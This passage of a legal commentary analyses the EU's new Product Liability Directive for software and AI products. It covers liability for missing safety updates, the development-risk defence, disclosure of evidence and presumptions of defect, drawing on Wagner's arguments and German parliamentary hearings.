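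The limit is sensible, since a manufacturer can't replace brakes over the internet, but hardware and software are not always easy to separate. Suppose the 2031 update lets the car drive itself at night, using a camera built for daylight, and the car hits a pedestrian. The camera works as well as it did in 2027. The better view is that the update is defective, because the manufacturer knew which camera it would run with.

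An AI system on its developer's servers raises no such problem, because it stays under the developer's control for as long as people can use it. A court hearing Anna's case would have no reason to assess the system as it was on the day she subscribed. Under Article 7(3), the court also could not find her version defective solely because a safer one was released a month after the accident.

Claims expire ten years after the manufacturer first supplied the product, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to emerge. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. Under recital 40, a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can amount to such a modification, and the law then treats the product as newly supplied at the time of the change. Software that people bought before the directive took effect may therefore come under it. A correction of May 2026 made the new rules start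 a day earlier, so they cover products first supplied on 9 December 2026.

### The missing update

A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to fix a product after selling it. Suppose the kitchen robots were secure when the company sold them in 2027. In 2029 researchers discover a vulnerability that lets someone take control of them over the home network, and the company does not fix it. A hacker exploits the vulnerability, and a robot burns its owner.

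The owner argues that the robot was defective because it lacked protection against a known attack. Under the 1985 directive, the company could have defended itself by showing that the robot was safe when it was sold. Article 11(2)(c) removes that defence if the defect is due to "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety" and supplying them was within the manufacturer's control. Since the company could have sent an update and did not, it is liable. It would not be liable if it had sent one and the owner had not installed it.

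According to the last sentence of recital 51, the directive imposes no obligation to provide updates. Wagner finds it a mystery why the lawmakers added this. In 2024 he wrote that "the opposite is true", at least for anyone who equates the threat of liability for breaching a duty with the duty itself. He reads Article 11(2)(c) as implying a duty to provide safety updates, which courts enforce through damages.

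The two statements are consistent if we consider what the owner could have demanded before the accident. As Wagner accepts, the directive gives no right to an update. Buyers can claim one only under a contract, usually from the seller rather than the manufacturer, based on a separate 2019 EU directive on digital content. The manufacturer can therefore choose to send no update and pay for the injuries instead. If it has to pay for all of them, it has much the same financial reason to send updates as it would if it had a duty to do so. But an owner whose vulnerable robot has not yet hurt anyone has no claim under the product liability directive.

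Wagner noted in 2022 that it was unclear how long the duty to provide updates lasts, and the adopted text sets no period. The ten-year limit on claims is an outer boundary, but it doesn't settle whether a company may stop updating a product after four years. Under Recital 30, a product's expected lifespan is a factor in the safety people can expect, which would suggest longer support for a boiler than for a toy.

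If the definition of control means that control lasts only as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, a company might try to end its liability by shutting down its update servers. A court could answer that the company chose to give up that ability and that the robot was already defective when the servers shut down. This argument works if the weakness was known at the time, but less well if researchers find it a year later.

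The lawmakers added no general duty to monitor products after sale. Product safety law requires manufacturers to follow up complaints, warn users and recall products if necessary, but the directive does not make them pay damages for failing to do so. It does make them liable for failing to supply updates, and a court may take a recall into account in deciding whether a product was defective. In 2025 Wagner attributed the lack of monitoring duties in the 1985 directive to the mistaken idea that product liability has nothing to do with breaches of duty.

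In practice the update rule will push software manufacturers to monitor their products anyway, since they can't fix a weakness they haven't noticed. The gap matters more for dangers that no update can fix. If it emerges after three years that the robots' batteries can catch fire, and nobody could have known this at the time of sale, a victim who complains that the company gave no warning must rely on national fault-based law.

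### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The battery case also raises the development-risk defence. Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Recital 52 refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a published paper describing the danger can defeat the defence even if nobody at the company had read it.

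The relevant period now includes the time the product remains under the manufacturer's control. Suppose a care robot mistakes a certain carpet pattern for stairs, stops abruptly and makes its user fall. If nobody could have discovered the problem before this accident, the defence may succeed. But if the accident becomes widely known and the developer still sends no update, the defence should fail against a claim by the next person who falls.

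Under Article 18, member states may depart from the defence. States whose law already makes manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects may keep their rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Other states may introduce such liability only for specific categories of products, and must show that it serves the public interest and is proportionate. They must also notify the Commission and wait up to six months for its non-binding opinion.

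The German bill kept the defence, and Wagner told parliament in 2026 that this was wise and right. His main reason was that the defence hardly ever applies. German courts do not allow it for manufacturing defects. For other defects, the test of defect already depends on what was possible at the relevant time, so safety technology invented later does not make the product defective in the first place. Wagner added that no manufacturer was known to have used the defence successfully in 40 years.

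Wagner also opposed abolishing the defence for particular kinds of product. German law already does this for authorised products containing genetically modified organisms, whose risks are especially hard to predict. He supported keeping that exception but saw no reason to add others. He argued that a state wanting to abolish the defence should do so for every manufacturer and every product, which Article 18 does not allow Germany to do.

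Wagner's reasons are less convincing for AI than for other products. For most of those 40 years, engineers fixed a product's behaviour before it was sold, whereas an autonomous or learning system is more likely to do something nobody foresaw. The absence of known cases also does not show how many injured people never sued because they expected the defence to succeed. And if the defence has never helped a manufacturer, abolishing it would cost manufacturers little. The exception for genetic engineering further weakens his position, because if unpredictable risks justify stricter liability there, they seem to justify it for AI systems that learn after sale too.

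A good reply on Wagner's side, however, is that a defect can be discoverable even when the system's behaviour is unpredictable. A bottling company cannot tell which of its bottles will burst, but it knows that a few will. Similarly, a developer may be unable to predict what its system will do on a given day but still know that such systems sometimes act in unexpected and dangerous ways. The defect is then the lack of safeguards against a known type of risk, such as limits on the force a robot can use or on the files an agent can delete. The defence would cover only dangers of a type that nobody had yet recognised.

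A state that abolished the defence for AI might therefore change very little. If Wagner is right about the concept of defect, a product is not defective when it injures someone through behaviour that no reasonable developer could have foreseen or prevented, so the injured person's claim fails before the defence comes up. A literal reading of recital 32 would help that person more than any use of Article 18. But the recital also refers to how software is *designed*, and a court could read it more narrowly. Under that reading, a developer that lets a robot keep learning in people's kitchens would have to limit what the robot can learn to do, and would be liable for unexpected behaviour that reasonable limits would have prevented.

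## Disclosure of evidence and presumptions of defect and causation

To prove that reasonable limits would have prevented a robot's behaviour, an injured person has to know what limits the developer set and which tests the developer ran. That information is usually in the developer's files. In recital 3 of the directive, the European Union (2024) gave the difficulty of obtaining evidence as one reason for replacing the 1985 law.

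Suppose Clara buys an autonomous lawnmower that steers by camera and is meant to stop its blades when it detects a person. While she is kneeling at a flower bed, it drives up and cuts her hand. The manufacturer says she must have reached under it. Article 10(1) leaves the burden of proof with Clara.

Clara can prove the damage with medical records, but proving the defect is harder. An engineer can take an ordinary mower apart and find a broken guard. Wagner pointed out in 2025 that software has no physical substance to examine, so he expected victims of complex software and AI to have even more trouble with proof. Clara's mower may look undamaged, and an update may have replaced the software version that injured her. Even a copy of that version might not help much, because no line of code in a trained image-recognition system explains why it missed her hand.

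### What each side must hand over

Under Article 9, Clara can ask the court to order disclosure once she has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Photographs of the wound, a doctor's report that it fits a rotating blade and a neighbour's statement that she was weeding would probably be enough, but merely saying that she hurt herself in a garden where a mower was running probably would not.

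The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. For Clara, that could mean the mower's log and camera images from that afternoon, the results of tests with kneeling people, and reports of similar accidents. She would find it harder to justify demanding the entire source code or the plans for next year's model. Citing recital 42, Wagner notes that the manufacturer may have to compile documents that do not yet exist. If the cost and effort are proportionate, the court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, rather than as a raw file of sensor readings, for example.

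EU law already gave owners of intellectual property and victims of cartels similar rights to evidence. According to Wagner, the only part without a precedent is the defendant's right to obtain evidence from the claimant, which the lawmakers added to the Commission's proposal. If the manufacturer shows that it needs evidence to defend itself, the court can order the claimant to disclose, for example, the records of an earlier hand injury. But the directive's presumption of defect for withholding evidence applies only against defendants. National law determines the consequences if a claimant refuses.

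### The fear of American discovery

In the United States, the parties to a lawsuit can demand large quantities of documents and testimony from each other before trial. This procedure, called discovery, can be so expensive that a defendant settles a weak claim to avoid it. Wagner argued in 2022 that the directive would not bring discovery to Europe. He thought the plausibility requirement alone reduces the risk of abusive orders to an acceptable level. The loser of a European lawsuit also usually pays the winner's legal costs, which makes it risky to sue merely to put pressure on a company. He cited a 2022 article by Gerald Spindler, a law professor at Göttingen, as taking the opposite view.

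DIHK, Germany's national chamber of commerce, also objected to the disclosure rules. Its comment on the first German draft, *Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), describes them as contrary to fundamental principles of German civil procedure and predicts that companies will have to keep elaborate records to protect themselves against fishing expeditions. In its comment on the later government bill, DIHK (2026) added that companies with valuable trade secrets would have to ask whether their know-how was still safe in Germany.

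Julian Kulaga, who spoke for the chamber at the April 2026 hearing, said that outside investors can finance collective lawsuits in Germany without much transparency, so a competitor might secretly fund one to obtain a start-up's algorithms, according to the Bundestag transcript. A court could punish misuse of such secrets with a fine of up to 100,000 euros or up to a year's detention, but he thought the deterrent would depend on what the secret was worth.

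Wagner's argument about legal costs does not dispel the concern that competitors could use disclosure for espionage. A competitor who wants an algorithm worth millions will risk paying the other side's lawyers. The plausibility requirement doesn't help much either if the competitor finances the claim of somebody who was actually injured. The court's power to restrict what the claimant sees is a better protection. Kulaga gave no example of such espionage, though EU law has provided for disclosure in cartel cases since 2014.

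Rupert Bellinghausen, the defence lawyer, feared that a lawsuit alone could pressure manufacturers into settling before any court had examined the facts. But he also said that claimants need help with evidence about AI, because they cannot look inside it. Felix Methmann, speaking for the consumer organisations, answered the general criticism by saying that the bill's measures were targeted and proportionate and did not amount to unlimited American discovery.

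The federal government estimated that the disclosure rules would cost German companies about 26,000 euros a year in total, and the state courts about 35,000. It evidently expects few disclosure orders. Since 26,000 euros would not cover one employee's salary, the estimate can hardly include the record-keeping that the chamber predicts.

By 2026, Wagner thought it too late for such objections and concentrated on how Germany should organise the right.

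### Wagner's proposals for German courts

The directive requires disclosure only during a lawsuit, but it allows national rules that require it earlier. The German bill did not include any, and Wagner agreed with that choice in his 2026 opinion. He expects the right to disclosure to have an effect before anyone sues. If Clara's claim is hopeless, the manufacturer has a reason to show her the log voluntarily, because seeing it may persuade her to drop the claim. If the manufacturer refuses, he advises claimants to sue for damages at once and force disclosure there.

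Methmann wanted a separate right to information, so that injured people could assess their chances before suing. He has a good point, because the rule on legal costs deters honest claimants as well as abusive ones. If Clara sues and the log shows she did reach under the mower, she will probably have to pay the manufacturer's lawyers. A manufacturer with a good defence might well warn her, but one with a doubtful defence has reason to stay silent and hope the costs deter her.

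Wagner also regretted that Clara would have no right to evidence from the product safety authorities, to which manufacturers must report dangerous products. But he doubted that the directive allows Germany to add such a right.

Wagner and the chamber of commerce both want *in camera* hearings to protect trade secrets. The manufacturer would show its secrets only to the court and to neutral people such as court-appointed experts, while the claimant and possibly her lawyer would be excluded. German law has no such procedure for civil cases. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive requires that at least one person from each side, and their lawyers, see the material, but Wagner points out that this applies only to lawsuits about the theft or misuse of secrets. He therefore thinks Germany is free to introduce *in camera* hearings for product liability and calls this urgent, though he did not expect parliament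 to do it in this bill.

Wagner admits that the procedure would restrict Clara's right to be heard, but argues that it helps her to enforce her claim. This is true if she would otherwise get no evidence, but less convincing if the court could protect the secret by letting her lawyer see it under a duty of confidentiality. An expert may conclude from the manufacturer's test results that the camera system was good enough, and Clara's side could not point out that nobody had tested it with kneeling people. A hearing in which her lawyers see the evidence but she does not would be fairer to her, and Wagner's broader description of *in camera* hearings in 2022 included this version.

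Wagner's most ambitious proposal is a right to evidence in every civil case. German law grants such a right to patent owners, investors and cartel victims, and the bill extends it to product liability, but people injured in road accidents or by defective medicines have none. He calls it absurd to treat patents and cartels as so much more important than severe injuries. The right in the bill apparently does not cover every claim arising from the same defective product. If the mower also destroyed a camera that Clara used only for work, she would have to claim for the camera under general tort law, without the new right.

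### When the court presumes a defect

Article 10(2) requires the court to presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaches safety law intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption by proving that the product was not defective.

If the manufacturer refuses to hand over the log, the court presumes that Clara's mower was defective. A company that is willing to lose her case can therefore keep a very valuable secret. The rule works less well if the log no longer exists, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A manufacturer that deletes its logs after a week may therefore have nothing to disclose. Recital 46 partly closes this gap by treating the absence of a legally required logging function as a breach of safety law. The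 AI Act requires such a function in high-risk systems, so Clara could rely on the missing log itself if the Act classified her mower as high-risk.

The standard example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Wagner expected this presumption to be particularly important for digital products, because of "digital manufacturing defects", where a product doesn't behave as its control software was meant to make it behave. If Clara lifts the mower and the blades keep turning, although according to the manual they should stop, she doesn't need an expert to show a malfunction.

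A failure to recognise her hand is a less clear case. The developer wanted the mower to stop for people, but may argue that no camera system recognises every hand in long grass and that this one performed as well as it could. The court would then have to decide whether the system misses too many hands, which is an ordinary question about design. Many AI errors are of this kind, so the presumption will help victims of AI less often than Wagner's remark suggests.

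Once the defect is established, Article 10(3) requires the court to presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. A cut hand, for example, is typical of a mower that doesn't recognise people. Wagner regards this as a restatement of prima facie evidence, which German courts already use. But a defendant can defeat prima facie evidence by showing a serious possibility that something else happened, whereas the directive requires the defendant to rebut a presumption. This matters in Bellinghausen's example from the hearing, where an artificial hip fails in a patient who runs marathons and the manufacturer may find it very difficult to prove that the running was to blame.

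### Claims that are too difficult to prove

Clara may still be unable to prove a defect after the manufacturer has disclosed everything. Article 10(4) then requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both, if proving them is excessively difficult for her and she shows that they are likely. Under recital 48, she must argue this difficulty but does not have to prove it, and nobody can require her to explain how the AI system works.

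Wagner thought in 2022 that the Commission's version of this rule, then Article 9(4), was confused and should probably be deleted. It required the claimant to show that the product had "contributed" to the damage. He could not see what this could mean other than "caused", and if the claimant has already proved causation, the court has nothing left to presume. The text also gave the defendant an express right to contest the claimant's difficulties and the likelihood of a defect, which he thought was too obvious to need stating. He argued that the rule lowered the standard of proof rather than creating a presumption, and that the lawmakers should have said so openly.

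He also doubted that anyone needed it. He asked on what grounds a court could still assume a defect if the product had complied with the law and had not malfunctioned, and the manufacturer had disclosed all its information without revealing one.

The adopted version answers two of Wagner's criticisms by dropping the word "contributed" and moving the right to contest from the article to the recital. The rule is still called a presumption, and his doubt about the need for it remains. The lawmakers also widened the rule by making technical or scientific complexity only the main example of what can make proof too difficult. They added that the rule applies "despite the disclosure of evidence", so it is meant for the situation that Wagner thought hopeless.

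Statistics could provide the grounds he was looking for. Suppose the disclosed reports show that Clara's model injures people three times as often as comparable mowers in similar gardens, and no expert can explain why. She cannot identify the fault, but the lower injury rate of the other mowers suggests that a safer design was possible. With an opaque AI system, such statistics may be the best evidence available.

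Wagner had earlier called for the rule's removal, but in 2025 he instead proposed a way to apply it. He observed that the defendant will dispute the likelihood, so the court's finding on it usually decides the case. He therefore wants "likely" to mean a probability of more than 50 per cent wherever the court can quantify it, as he thinks it regularly can for causation.

For example, Clara might claim that fumes from the mower's defective battery gave her asthma, which has many other causes. If 8 in 10,000 people exposed to the fumes develop asthma in a year, compared with 2 in 10,000 similar people who were not, the fumes account for 6 of the 8 cases, or 75 per cent. Clara would pass Wagner's test if nothing else distinguished her from the others. If the figures were 3 and 2, the fumes would account for only one case in three, and she would fail.

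This threshold would help claimants in Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true. But it would add little in Ireland, where civil claimants already have to show only that a fact is more likely than not. Recital 48 partly supports Wagner, because it explains the rule as a response to the high degree of probability that national law "often" requires.

Wagner's old concern is strongest when the court presumes both the defect and the causal link. Suppose it is 60 per cent likely that a mower is defective and, if it is, 60 per cent likely that the defect caused the injury. Each probability exceeds 50 per cent, but the probability that a defect caused the injury is only 36 per cent. The manufacturer would have to pay for an accident that a defect probably did not cause. Courts that decide ordinary cases on the balance of probabilities can face the same problem, so it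 is not a decisive objection to the rule.

### Breaking safety law and complying with it

The remaining presumption conflicts with the definition of defect. Under Article 10(2)(b), a product that breaches mandatory safety requirements is only presumed defective, but under Article 7(1), a product that lacks the safety required by law is defective. Suppose a regulation requires a mower's blades to stop within two seconds of contact, and Clara's take four. If the breach only creates a presumption, the manufacturer can try to rebut it by proving that a guard made the mower just as safe, but that would not disprove the defect if the breach is itself one.

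In 2024 Wagner argued that the reference to legal requirements in Article 7(1) changed nothing. He warned against reading it to mean that any breach of law makes a product defective. On that reading, a manufacturer whose diesel cars break emissions rules would be liable for their crashes, although dirty exhaust does not make a crash more likely. He therefore considers only safety rules relevant, and only if they are meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

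This result is sensible, but one of his arguments for it is weak. He cites recital 34 as saying that safety legislation does not in itself create a presumption of defect. That sentence concerns interventions such as product recalls. If it concerned breaches of safety law, it would contradict Article 10(2)(b).

In 2025 Wagner attributed the conflict to an oversight. Parliament had widened the definition of defect, and apparently nobody adjusted the presumption when the text was finalised. A year later, he told the German parliament that a breach cannot both establish a defect and merely create a presumption of one. He thought it risky for Germany to choose between the two provisions, and understandable that the bill copied both. The CJEU would have to resolve the contradiction.

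The court could give each provision its own role. A breach of a rule that fixes a level of safety, such as the two-second limit, would establish the defect. A breach of a rule about records or procedures would create a presumption of defect, because a missing log does not itself make a mower dangerous. Many of the AI Act's duties are procedural. Others are so general that Clara would gain little by relying on them. For example, to prove that the mower lacked an "appropriate" level of accuracy, she would need much the same evidence as to prove that it was defective.

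The manufacturer may also argue that its mower complied with every safety rule. Article 11(1)(d) exempts it from liability if the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". The 1985 directive had a similar exemption for mandatory rules, but it almost never applied because a rule had to dictate the dangerous feature. The new text omits the word "mandatory". Wagner conceded in 2024 that the lawmakers might have wanted compliance to be a full defence, but he rejected that reading. Recital 49 limits the exemption to cases where compliance was precisely the reason for the defect.

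Suppose the safety rules require mowers to recognise a standing adult, and Clara's mower meets this requirement but fails to recognise people who kneel. The rules did not prevent the manufacturer from testing with kneeling people too. On Wagner's reading, it remains liable if a reasonable manufacturer would have done so. The exemption would apply only if the law had required the feature that injured her.

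Wagner thinks a full defence would be particularly inappropriate for new technologies, whose risks are still partly unknown when lawmakers write rules such as the AI Act. By 2025 he considered the dispute less important in practice. He thinks most safety rules are as general as the concept of defect, so a court that finds a product defective will usually also find that it broke such a rule. The defence therefore matters mainly where regulators or standards bodies have turned general duties into precise tests, as in the example of the standing adult.
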